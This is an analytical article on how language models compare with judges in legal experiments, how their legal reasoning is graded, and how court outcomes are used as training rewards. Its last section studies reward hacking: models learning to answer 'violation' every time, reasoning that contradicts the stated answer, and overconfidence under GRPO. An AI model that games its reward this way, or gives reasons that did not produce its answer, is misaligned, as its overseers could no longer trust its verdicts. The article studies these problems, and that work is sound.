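Posner and Saran ran fourteen further tests with other models and settings. In twelve, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. Some of the newer models were more formalist than the students. Gemini 3 Pro's average distance from each group was almost exactly that of a model that always followed the precedent.

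Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When the prompt said that real judges consider sympathy, its answers mentioned Horvat's later efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them as irrelevant. When the prompt told it to decide as a legal realist, it still affirmed his conviction every time and gave policy reasons. Yet it could predict that fictional judges with different philosophies would disagree about the case, so unfamiliarity with other approaches doesn't explain its decisions. Its answers did depend on the defendant when one prompt asked it, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran count this as a step toward the human judges, but by their own description GPT-4o became harsher on the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

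### The car accident

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) uses a more ordinary dispute with a clearer answer. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain and other non-financial harm at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. In the study, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

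Three details varied, each with two options, which made eight versions. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both friends lived in the other state at the time. Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. Rodgers had since moved to either Wyoming or South Dakota, and Parker sued there.

The last detail matters because the two courts choose the applicable law differently. Wyoming has a *rule*, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a *standard*, a looser test that requires judgment. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived, because South Dakota's highest court had decided similar cases that way. Sympathy never changes the correct answer, so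 the eight versions need only four rows:

| Court | Accident | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |

The judges followed the law in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. A judge who always chose Nebraska would have done slightly better, with 54%. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran each of the eight versions 25 times on GPT-5, which gave the correct answer in all 200 runs.

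Unlike in the war crimes appeal, the judges showed no sign of favoring the more sympathetic person, but they seemed to favor full compensation. They chose the correct law in 70% of cases when that law had no cap on damages (23 of 33) and in only 32% when it had one (9 of 28). Posner and Saran call this "cap aversion", though they acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish it. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) provides some outside support, as it also reports some bias toward plaintiffs in a database of real vehicle accident cases.

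Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the law of the friends' home state everywhere. None of the models favored the more sympathetic person, though both Llama models and GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did.

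### Did the models judge better?

The gap between 52% and 100% depends heavily on South Dakota, which supplied 48 of the 61 judges' cases. Posner and Saran doubt that the state's standard allows only one answer. Under the legal guidance in the file, a shared home state is only "likely to be" the one with the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and considered the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. That choice is a defensible use of a loose standard, but it counts as an error under the answer key.

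In Wyoming, where the rule is clear, 10 of 13 judges (77%) chose the correct law. Two of the other three avoided the cap by invoking an exception for laws that offend public policy. Only one judge departed from the rule without such a justification, so GPT-5's lead over the judges is much less impressive where the correct answer is most certain.

Some of the South Dakota answers were plain legal mistakes rather than uses of discretion. Of the 17 judges who avoided the cap in the last row of the table, nine reasoned that the friends no longer lived in the same state, but the law depends on where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers to that version, and GPT-5 never did.

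The experiment also can't show that rules restrain judges more than standards do. Judges were right more often in Wyoming (77%) than in South Dakota (46%), but the two courts' laws differ in what they require as well as in how much freedom they leave. A judge who ignored the instructions and always applied the law of the accident site would score 100% in Wyoming and 0% in South Dakota. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary with the same title as their article, report that judges in the South Dakota versions tended to decide that way. The tendency was slight (26 of 48). The published article finds at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, or that the law influenced them at all.

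A larger problem is that both studies count departures from the law as errors. Posner and Saran keep this definition for consistency but question it, because a judge may depart from the law to avoid an injustice, and such departures may help the law develop and keep public trust. The judges who resisted the cap in the experiment were departing from the law at the time, but soon afterward, in 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial.

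*Judge AI* offers another reason to doubt that the models judge better, though it is weaker than it looks. The models decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did, and few people think students judge better than judges. But students could be better than judges at applying one precedent to one question in under an hour and still be worse at most of the job, such as managing a trial or foreseeing how a ruling will affect later cases.

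The judges also worked under harder conditions than usual, with no clerks, no colleagues to consult and little time. All 200 model runs used GPT-5. The results are good evidence that recent models can apply a stated legal test accurately to a long file, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would recognize when the test should be set aside.

### Holmes, Hart and Dworkin on who made the mistake

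In the last row of the table, a model applies the Kansas cap, as the answer key requires, and the court awards the full $750,000, as 17 of 23 judges did. Three well-known theories of law lead to different conclusions about whether the model or the court is wrong.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He was thinking of a client who wants to know what will happen, not what ought to. On this account, both the model and the answer key are wrong, because the law Parker would face in this court is a 74% chance of full compensation. A model that gave full compensation a 74% probability would have described the law correctly, even in the cases where a judge applied the cap.

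Holmes's account suits a prompt that asks for a forecast. It doesn't suit one that tells the model to be the judge, as Posner and Saran's prompts do, because judges can't decide a case by predicting their own ruling and need some other reason to choose a side.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have a clear core and an uncertain edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's toy car. At the edge, the existing law doesn't settle the case, so the judge has discretion to decide it. In the core, a court can be wrong even though its ruling is final, much as a referee's bad call still counts.

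On Hart's account, Wyoming's rule is in the core, so a model that disagrees with a Wyoming judge who ignores the accident site is right about the law. South Dakota's standard is at least partly at the edge. If the legal materials leave the choice open, neither the model nor the court made a legal mistake, and the ruling settles the question only from then on. A researcher who accepts this should mark answers right or wrong only in the clear cases and record the open ones as choices.

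The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this view. He argued that law includes both rules and the moral principles behind them, so even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Two judges dissented. A formalist could say that the majority departed from the written law, and Hart could say that it used its discretion, but Dworkin thought it had found what the law already was.

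In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin held that judges should look for the interpretation that fits past legal decisions and also shows them in their best moral light. On this view, a model that disagrees with a court may be right, even in a hard case, and the strength of the court's ruling as evidence depends on its reasons. The judges who gave Parker full compensation would be right about the law if a principle of full compensation best explains and justifies South Dakota's cases, and wrong if they merely preferred the result. It is hard to build an answer key this way because Dworkin offers no agreed procedure for checking an interpretation. People who weigh principles differently will reach different answers and each think they are right.

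Whether a model should match the written law or the judges' rulings depends on its job. A model that forecasts rulings should match what courts do, including when they depart from the written law. The written law is the better standard for testing whether a model can apply the law, as long as the law is clear. Where the law leaves a choice, the answer key should accept every answer it allows. A model that advises clients needs to know both the law and how judges rule. Parker's lawyer would want to know that the South Dakota cases favor the cap and that three judges in four might not apply it.

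### Mercy and bias leave the same label

The realist case for departures is strongest when judges depart for good reasons, but a label doesn't record the reason. Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out, but those feelings range from compassion to prejudice.

The judges who reversed Horvat's conviction even though the precedent supported it may have had different motives. Some may have thought his work for reconciliation deserved mercy. Others may have taken his regret as a sign that he never intended the crimes, which Posner and Saran concede could make the regret legally relevant. Others may have preferred a Croat to a Serb, because the two profiles differed in nationality as well as in remorse. All these judges would get the same label, "reversed", and their written reasons wouldn't show which motive each had.

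This limits what a model can learn about judges from their opinions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, three law-trained annotators classified 220 Supreme Court opinions on fourteen contrasts, such as whether judges should follow strict rules or consider consequences, and whether a law must be moral to be valid. Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the leading models agreed with them nearly as often. Every contrast except the justice's attitude to precedent helped the models predict a justice's answers, even on its own.

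So models can recognize the philosophies that judges express. But a profile based on the war crimes judges' opinions would have described a concern for precedent and legal policy and missed how the defendant affected their votes. Correctly predicting a formalist's vote also doesn't show what a model values, just as it wouldn't show what a lawyer values.

The same problem arises when we try to explain a model's verdict. Suppose a statute requires courts to evict any tenant who is more than 30 days behind with the rent. One judge lets a tenant stay because she fell behind while she was in the hospital. Another lets a tenant stay because the two of them go to the same church. The label is "tenant wins" in both cases. A model that answers "evict" both times disagrees equally with the merciful judge and the biased one. It might be treating tenants equally, giving no weight to illness, or just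 following an instruction to apply the statute. A model that answers "stay" both times agrees with both judges, and its answers might reflect compassion, bias against landlords, or a mistake about the deadline.

A researcher can narrow the possibilities by changing one detail at a time. If the model no longer lets the first tenant stay when the researcher removes the hospital visit, its answer depends on her illness. If its answer to the second case changes with the tenant's church, that is evidence of bias. The test doesn't show why the answer depends on a detail. A model may favor sick tenants because it gives weight to their suffering, or because sick tenants usually won in the cases it learned from.

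GPT-5's perfect score leaves the same uncertainty. It applied the cap to a badly injured woman every time the answer key required it, but its task was to decide which state's law applied, not whether the cap was fair. A model that would have rated the cap as very unfair could have given the same 200 answers. GPT-4o's mistakes are slightly more informative. In 7 of the 21 runs in which it wrongly avoided the cap, it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason to apply Nebraska law. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned the cap, although some may well have had it in mind.

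## Does matching the outcome show sound legal reasoning?

In December 2018 a Turkish prisoner's wife posted him 61 pages of internet printouts. He said they covered physiotherapy exercises and a real-estate course, but the prison withheld them without considering their content. In *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights considered whether this violated Article 10, which protects the freedom to receive information. Four held that it didn't, mainly because checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff. Three dissented because the ban covered every printout, made no exception for health or education, and had never been weighed properly against prisoners' rights.

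The label for *Tergek* is "no violation". A model could match it with a bad argument, such as that prisoners have no freedom of expression, although all seven judges agreed that they do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a much better argument but answered "violation". It reasoned that the prison had excluded a whole category of documents without examining them, and that the Turkish courts had not really balanced the interests at stake. Those were also among the dissenters' main reasons.

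The model's argument had flaws that the dissent did not. It relied partly on an earlier letter from the prisoner's sister, but the Court had ruled the complaint about that letter inadmissible because the Turkish courts had already put the matter right. Still, a yes-or-no score gives this argument zero and the bad one full marks. The "correct" answer could also change, because the Chamber's ruling was not final. The case went to the larger panel in September 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025).

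### Better arguments without better predictions

GPT-5.4's answers in *Tergek* come from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, which compared the quality of the model's arguments with the accuracy of its predictions. The researchers collected 30 Article 10 cases published from April 2025 onward. For each case, they gave the model the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, then asked it to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict the outcome.

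In these cases, Strasbourg judges usually ask in turn whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". One prompt let the model choose its method, another gave it these four steps as written by a legal expert, and the third told it to work out the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

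Three senior law students graded the answers in 22 of the cases. They saw answers to two of the three prompts side by side, so each prompt's rating covers 20 cases. They rated how fully the model handled each step, compared with the Court's own assessment, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. Three other models graded the answers the same way.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Students' rating of the steps | Models' rating of the steps |
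|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 0.82 | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's four steps | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Court's guide | 0.77 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always "violation" | 0.77 | | |

The prompt that produced the best arguments got 17 of 22 cases right, one fewer than the most accurate prompt. With so few cases, that score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 90%, so the one-case difference doesn't show that better reasoning makes predictions worse. In this study, a large improvement in the ratings of the arguments brought no visible gain in accuracy, and no prompt clearly did better than giving the same answer in every case.

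The researchers also compared individual answers. Answers with correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. The correlation between rating and correctness was only 0.08, but with only 60 rated answers, the true correlation could still be about 0.3. The uncertainty is even larger than this suggests because the 60 answers concern only 22 cases.

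The expert's prompt may also have contained a mistake. As printed, its last step tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary, which is backwards. If GPT-5.4 received that wording, it did not follow it in at least one case, *Tergek*, where it described the ban as unnecessary and predicted a violation. The mistake could have affected other answers.

Half of the 30 cases may also have been in the model's training data, which ran to the end of August 2025. Its accuracy barely exceeded the majority baseline, so it had probably memorized few of the results.

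A deeper problem is that the reasoning scores are not fully independent of the outcome. The students compared the model's reasoning with the majority's, so a model that argues well for the losing side may lose marks for both its prediction and its argument. In *Tergek*, the answers the study discusses scored only 2 for necessity. The study suggests that the model lacked the Court's unstated understanding that prisons need a workable system. But the three dissenters, whose dissent the study doesn't mention, accepted that prisons face practical difficulties and still found a violation.

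### Can models grade the arguments?

Paying lawyers to grade arguments is expensive, so researchers would like models to do it. The three model graders in the Strasbourg study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, but their ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.33, 0.16 and 0.24. The models agreed more with one another than with the students, and the study concludes that they are consistent but can't replace people.

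The students' ratings were unreliable, though. They were usually within one point of each other, but nearly all were near the top of the scale, so they would often be that close by chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The students' alpha was only 0.09. With ratings this noisy, even a perfect grader would correlate with the students' average at only about 0.5. The weak correlations are a good reason not to rely on these model graders, but they may be due as much to the rating scale as to the models.

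### Turning a judgment into a tree of issues

People agree more when the questions are narrower. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, with each case broken into separate issues.

In one LEGIT case, a family sued an insurance company after a man's death. The company had to pay only if the death was an insured accident, meaning that it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depended on whether the man had died from choking or from an existing medical condition. The court dismissed the claim. LEGIT arranges the case as a tree, with the claim and the court's final order at the root, the questions that decide the claim below it, and further questions below those. Each entry records what the parties argued and what the court concluded.

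A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, built the trees from the judgments and then revised them. Lee and colleagues checked and corrected the 300 trees they use for testing. The model under test gets the facts and the claim, and has to predict the order and explain it. The right order earns 5 points. *Coverage* earns up to 2 points, divided equally among the issues, for raising the issues in the tree. *Correctness* earns up to 3, divided in the same way, for reaching the court's conclusion on them. These are the scores of three possible answers to a case with four issues:

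| Answer | Order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, no issues discussed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Right order, three issues raised, two of them correct | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Wrong order, all four issues raised and correct | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A lucky guess gets the same total score as a full analysis that goes wrong at the last step, so the three separate scores are more informative than their sum.

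Two groups of Korean lawyers used this method to grade answers to 44 of the cases, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.87. GPT and Gemini graders agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while a small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.20. The models tended to grade too generously because they accepted legal concepts that were merely similar to the right one. The model graders also agreed more with each other when they used the tree than when they gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 10, even though they could refer to the whole judgment when giving the single mark.

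These figures aren't directly comparable with the Strasbourg students' 0.09. The answers came from twelve models of very different ability, which makes good and bad answers easier to tell apart. Part of the agreement may also come from the final order, which is worth half the points and is easy to check. But it is clearer whether an answer discusses the cause of death than whether its analysis deserves a 4 or a 5.

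An answer gets no credit under LEGIT's tree for a good point that the court overlooked, and the court's conclusion on each issue counts as correct. Using several labels instead of one makes lucky guesses much less likely to score well, but every label still comes from the same judges. Gemini extracted the facts from the entire judgment, including the reasoning, so they may also reveal some of the answers.

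GPT-4.1 scored highest of the twelve models, at 5.71 out of 10, though all twelve are now old. A model was much more likely to get an issue wrong when it missed the questions below that issue or answered them incorrectly, so reasoning and results were linked here. Lee and colleagues also used the score as a training signal.

### A rubric from German law exams

LEGIT takes its criteria from each judgment. Criteria can also come from the method that a country's lawyers learn in law school. German students learn to solve a case in four steps. Suppose someone leaves a restaurant with another guest's umbrella, thinking it is their own. The student first asks whether this was theft, then defines theft, which requires knowingly taking another person's property. Next, the student applies the definition to the facts and finds that the guest didn't know the umbrella belonged to someone else. Finally,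 the student concludes that there was no theft.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this method, with 596 exam cases and 531 short questions. Its rubric for the exam cases has ten criteria, and those tied to the four steps carry 90 of the 100 points. The standard is an expert's written solution, not a court's ruling. A German judgment would be an awkward model answer because it states the result first and then justifies it.

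On 15 cases written for the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 averaged 67 to 69 points. People working without AI, most of them law students, averaged 50, and people who could use AI averaged 66. GPT-5.4-mini assigned these scores, so Nagl and colleagues also had three reviewers grade each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest marks the reviewers gave the same answer differed by 24 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76.

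That is much better than in the Strasbourg study, but the model did worse on the answers that matter most here, those written by models. The correlation was 0.64 for those answers and 0.76 for answers by people, with or without AI. The researchers also tested how close each grader came to the mark given by the person who had set the case. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five human reviewers on the human answers, but none on the models' answers. There were only 15 answers by models, so this is more a warning than a firm result.

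In *BenGER*, as in LEGIT, good reasoning and correct results usually went together. In the rare exceptions, a model typically either applied the law to the facts well but gave an answer that contradicted its own argument, or applied the law badly but reached the right answer. The link may look stronger than it is, because the same grader scored both the reasoning and the result after being given the expert's solution, and a wrong result could have lowered the reasoning score.

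The type of case probably explains some of the contrast with Strasbourg. Lee and colleagues kept only cases in which the law determined the order, so a mistake about one condition could easily change the result. In *Tergek*, the judges agreed on nearly all the facts and most of the legal test, but disagreed about how much weight to give the prison's workload. A matching outcome is therefore better evidence of sound reasoning when judges have little to weigh, as long as the model can't score well by giving the most common answer.

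### Which facts mattered?

A less demanding test is to ask which facts in a case support the outcome. Researchers call the passages that state these facts *rationales*. If experts agreed on the rationales, a researcher could check whether a model relied on the right ones without grading a whole argument.

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) had two specialists in human rights law mark the relevant facts in Strasbourg cases and found only weak agreement between them. The specialists disagreed mostly because the task left the legal context too vague. For instance, a fact about a delay matters a lot if the complaint is about slow proceedings, but hardly at all if it is about a biased judge. More precise instructions would presumably remove some of the disagreement, but not the part that comes from different views of the case.

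Models' rationales do much worse. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained LEGAL-BERT, the small classifier from 2020, to predict violations and used two techniques to extract the text fragments that most influenced its predictions. For ten cases, a legal expert read only these fragments and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The fragments failed both tests in nine of the ten cases with one technique and in seven with the other.

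Many of the fragments were broken sentences, such as "stated that, based". Another expert, who knew that the Court had found a violation, chose whole paragraphs that told a coherent story, and these were far more often sufficient. Yet the technique that failed in seven cases scored best on automatic measures of how much the fragments affected the classifier's confidence, so text can influence a program's prediction without being what a lawyer would call a reason.

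The study covers ten cases, one expert's judgments and an old type of program. The techniques may also have cut meaningful passages into useless fragments, so the fragments don't prove that the classifier relied on nonsense. A current chatbot can write fluent reasons, but they may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

Namazov and colleagues also found a more basic problem in the 2019 dataset by Chalkidis and colleagues, a standard answer key for Strasbourg cases. Of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation", 2,612 had ended on procedural grounds because they were inadmissible. A program could therefore be marked correct for finding "no violation" in a case where the Court never decided the merits.

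### The court's opinion as a standard

The court's written opinion, the obvious standard for a model's argument in a contested case, is written to defend a decision and doesn't necessarily describe how the judges reached it. US Supreme Court justices, for example, vote in private soon after the oral argument, before one of them drafts the opinion. Drafting sometimes changes a justice's mind, but the published opinion is still written to support one result. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy for the defendant, though it seems to have affected their votes.

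An opinion may also be a compromise. If two judges in a majority of four think a ban is justified by security and the other two by staff workload, the author may include both reasons or write vaguely enough for all four to sign. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. In *Tergek*, the majority accepted that the ban had a legal basis in "either section 62 or section 68(3)" of a Turkish law, without choosing between them. The judges may have disagreed, or thought the choice didn't matter because the prisoner had not disputed the point. The Strasbourg study marked GPT-5.4 down for a vague conclusion on this step, and described the Court's own conclusions as always firm.

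Opinions also leave things out. Ní Chinnéide (2025) points out in *Procedural and substantive deference* that in an earlier case about Turkish prisons, the Court found no legal basis for seizing prisoners' manuscripts, even though the prisoners had not raised the issue. The *Tergek* majority didn't explain why it took a different approach. A grader who treats the majority's opinion as complete could mark a model down for discussing at length an objection that three judges considered serious.

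If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the dissent's reasoning would probably have become the Court's. GPT-5.4's prediction would then have been correct, and the same argument would have been much closer to the standard.

The main reply to these objections is that courts are accountable for the reasons they publish. The losing side can challenge those reasons on appeal, but not the judge's private motives, and later courts have to follow the reasons or explain why they don't apply. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* takes a similar view, and ranks sound reasoning above accurate prediction because sound reasoning makes courts legitimate in a democracy.

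The reply is convincing when the aim is to test whether a model can justify a verdict, because a grader can check whether the law and the facts support the model's argument. It is less convincing when the aim is to learn how the model will decide other cases. For each case, GPT-5.4 generated about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning that OpenAI doesn't disclose, so the published argument may not be what led to the prediction. Changing one fact, as in the eviction example, would help to test this. If the model rejected the ban because the prison hadn't examined the printouts, it should be more likely to accept the ban when told that the prison had read them and found coded messages.

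A dissent also gives public reasons, so a fair rubric would draw on both opinions. When the judges split, the rubric could accept either conclusion and require the model to answer the best argument on the other side. In *Tergek*, a model that found a violation would have to address the prison's workload, and one that found no violation would have to address the lack of any exception for medical or educational material. For courts that publish no dissents, an expert would have to write the other side's argument.

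## What does a model learn when case outcomes are its training reward?

Researchers also use court rulings to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A *verifiable reward* comes from checking the answer against a known one. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final number or run the code.

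Decided cases look suitable for the same treatment. In ordinary *supervised training*, a model learns to imitate worked examples, and somebody has to supply the reasoning in them. An outcome reward needs only the facts and the result, which court registers hold for millions of cases, and checking the model's verdict against the recorded one takes almost no work. The model works out its own reasoning, but nobody checks whether that reasoning is good.

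### How GRPO uses a ruling

Much of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets the facts of *Handyside* and writes four answers, each with an argument and a verdict. Three say "no violation", as the Court did, and one says "violation". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*:

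right answers: (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 ≈ +0.58

wrong answer: (0 − 0.75) / 0.43 ≈ −1.73

Training then makes the words of the three right answers slightly more likely and the words of the wrong answer less likely. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keep the process stable. The cycle repeats over thousands of cases.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a right verdict reinforces every step before it, including any bad ones. If one of the three right answers had argued that books for children have no protection under the Convention, that argument would have received +0.58. An answer that reasoned exactly as Judge Mosler did in his dissent would have received −1.73.

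### What the reward could teach by mistake

If a court finds a violation in 77% of its cases, a model that always answers "violation" earns an average reward of 0.77. Another model reads the cases and recognizes 80% of the violations but only 40% of the non-violations. It can partly tell the two apart, but it earns only 0.71 (0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.40), less than the model that ignores the facts.

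GRPO also makes it hard for a model to stop always answering "violation". Once every sampled answer is "violation", they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero, even in the 23% of cases where they are wrong. Training on equal numbers of violations and non-violations would help, because always answering "violation" would then average a reward of 0.50, while the model that reads the cases would average 0.60. As with a balanced test set, though, the cases would no longer reflect how often the court finds a violation.

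A model can pick up the habits of particular courts in the same way. If the facts name a city whose judges grant far more asylum claims than judges elsewhere, the model gets more reward by taking the city into account. That is useful for forecasting but wrong for a model meant to apply one national law. Zambrano's programs for individual French judges suggest that rulings contain such habits, though nobody appears to have measured how much of them a model picks up through GRPO.

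Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing. Suppose a court convicted an innocent person on a false confession, and only one of a model's four answers treats the confession as unreliable. That answer gets −1.73, and the three that accept the confession get +0.58 each. If courts usually accept false confessions, training on their verdicts will consistently push the model to accept them too. This effect is also hypothetical, since no study seems to have trained models on verdicts with known errors and measured the result.

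### What experiments have measured

The best-documented harm is reasoning that doesn't match the answer. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on about 8,400 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese judicial exam dataset, with a standard reward for the right answer. Accuracy on new questions rose from 29.3% to 58.5%. In a pilot run, however, the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning rose from 7% to 31%, for example by naming only one of two options the reasoning had endorsed. After the main training run, 285 of the 1,236 right answers had this kind of mismatch.

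The share of answers that were both right and consistent rose from 28.5% to 45.0% after training, so the model did not simply get worse at reasoning. But the gain disappeared when Lin and colleagues recombined the options into new questions, where the share was 14.5% before training and 14.6% after. The model had probably learned a lot about how options in the original questions relate to one another, which would not help with new combinations.

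Their own method penalizes contradictions and mixes recombined questions into the training data. It raised the two shares to 54.4% and 28.9%, with slightly lower accuracy on the original questions (56.4%). The reward for consistency needs only a small general-purpose model that can identify which options the reasoning endorses. But consistent reasoning can still be wrong, and these were exam questions, which have settled answers. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a model trained on rulings.

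GRPO can also make a model overconfident when outcomes depend partly on chance, as rulings do when the result depends on which judge gets the case. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced this to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a model reads cases from the 77% court and gives two answers to each, a 77% and a 95% probability of a violation. A logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, should favor the 77% answer on average. These are the advantages of the 95% answer:

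| | Without dividing | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Court finds a violation (77% of cases) | +0.11 | +1 |
| Court finds no violation (23% of cases) | −0.76 | −1 |
| Average | −0.09 | +0.54 |

Without the division, the 95% answer loses on average because its rare mistakes are penalized so heavily. Dividing makes every win and loss the same size, so the answer that wins more often comes out ahead, however overconfident it is.

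In their experiment with real biological data, the model's stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and 4 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, leaves out the division for this reason and notes that the division can also distort probabilities in other directions. Neither study used court cases, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

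### Adding to the outcome reward

Several groups have tried to make the reward depend on more than the verdict. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 multiple-choice questions rather than court rulings. The reward is 0.9 for the right option, 0.1 for the correct format, and up to 0.2 for reasoning that another model judges legally valid. A right answer with invalid reasoning can therefore score 1.0, while a wrong answer can score at most 0.3.

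Supervised training raised the model's average score on three Chinese legal benchmarks from 46.6% to 48.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50.4%. The headline score of 53.2% was measured after other agents had also reviewed and revised the answers. Cai and colleagues report that adding the legal validity reward made training faster and more accurate, but acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's step-by-step reasoning.

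*Legal∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,981 training items drawn from the CAIL2018 criminal judgments and from exam questions. It multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor that depends on *information gain*, which is how much the reasoning raised the model's internal score for its answer. With the paper's settings, the factor is 0.50 if the reasoning left the score unchanged, 0.73 if it raised the score by 5 units, and 0.27 if it lowered it by 5. This discourages reasoning that has no bearing on the answer. But a one-sided argument can also raise the score, so the factor may reward confident advocacy as much as sound analysis.

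A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 67.6 over five tasks after supervised training, 70.5 with an ordinary outcome reward and 73.5 with information gain. About three quarters of the total gain came from predicting prison sentences, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 67.1%. The supervised stage used only 450 worked examples, so some of the improvement may come from practice on thousands more questions.

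*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rulings most directly. Its method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains a model on Chinese criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026, with about 240,000 for supervised training and 9,691 for reinforcement learning. The model has to write out the facts, the articles of law, the charge and the sentence as four steps. Three quarters of the reward depends on matching the court's articles, charge and sentence in the right format. Another 6% is for including all four steps at a reasonable length, and the remaining 19% is for consistency between them.

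The consistency checks partly reward typical answers. They measure whether the articles usually go with such facts, whether the charge goes with the articles, and whether the sentence is common for the charge. If sentences for a charge average 12 months with a standard deviation of 6, a prediction of 12 months scores 1 on the last check and a prediction of 24 months scores 0.14, even if the crime was unusually serious and the court imposed 24 months. The bias is probably mild, because the outcome part of the reward has more weight and favors matching the court's actual decision, but it lowers the reward for correct answers in the unusual cases where judgment matters most.

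Kang and colleagues also adapted rival rewards to the same data and the same 3-billion-parameter model, which makes this the most useful comparison of the designs. Scores are out of 100:

| Training | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 87.3 | 84.7 | 39.1 |
| Outcome reward | 89.6 | 86.9 | 45.4 |
| Information gain (Dai and colleagues) | 90.4 | 88.1 | 47.9 |
| Issue-tree rubrics | 91.1 | 89.6 | 48.8 |
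| Juris Policy Optimization | 92.9 | 92.1 | 53.6 |

The ordinary outcome reward improved every score, and each richer reward improved them further. But the best-scoring method also changes how strongly training adjusts individual words. In a step-by-step comparison, the new reward accounted for only 3.5 points of the method's 8.2-point lead over the outcome reward on sentencing.

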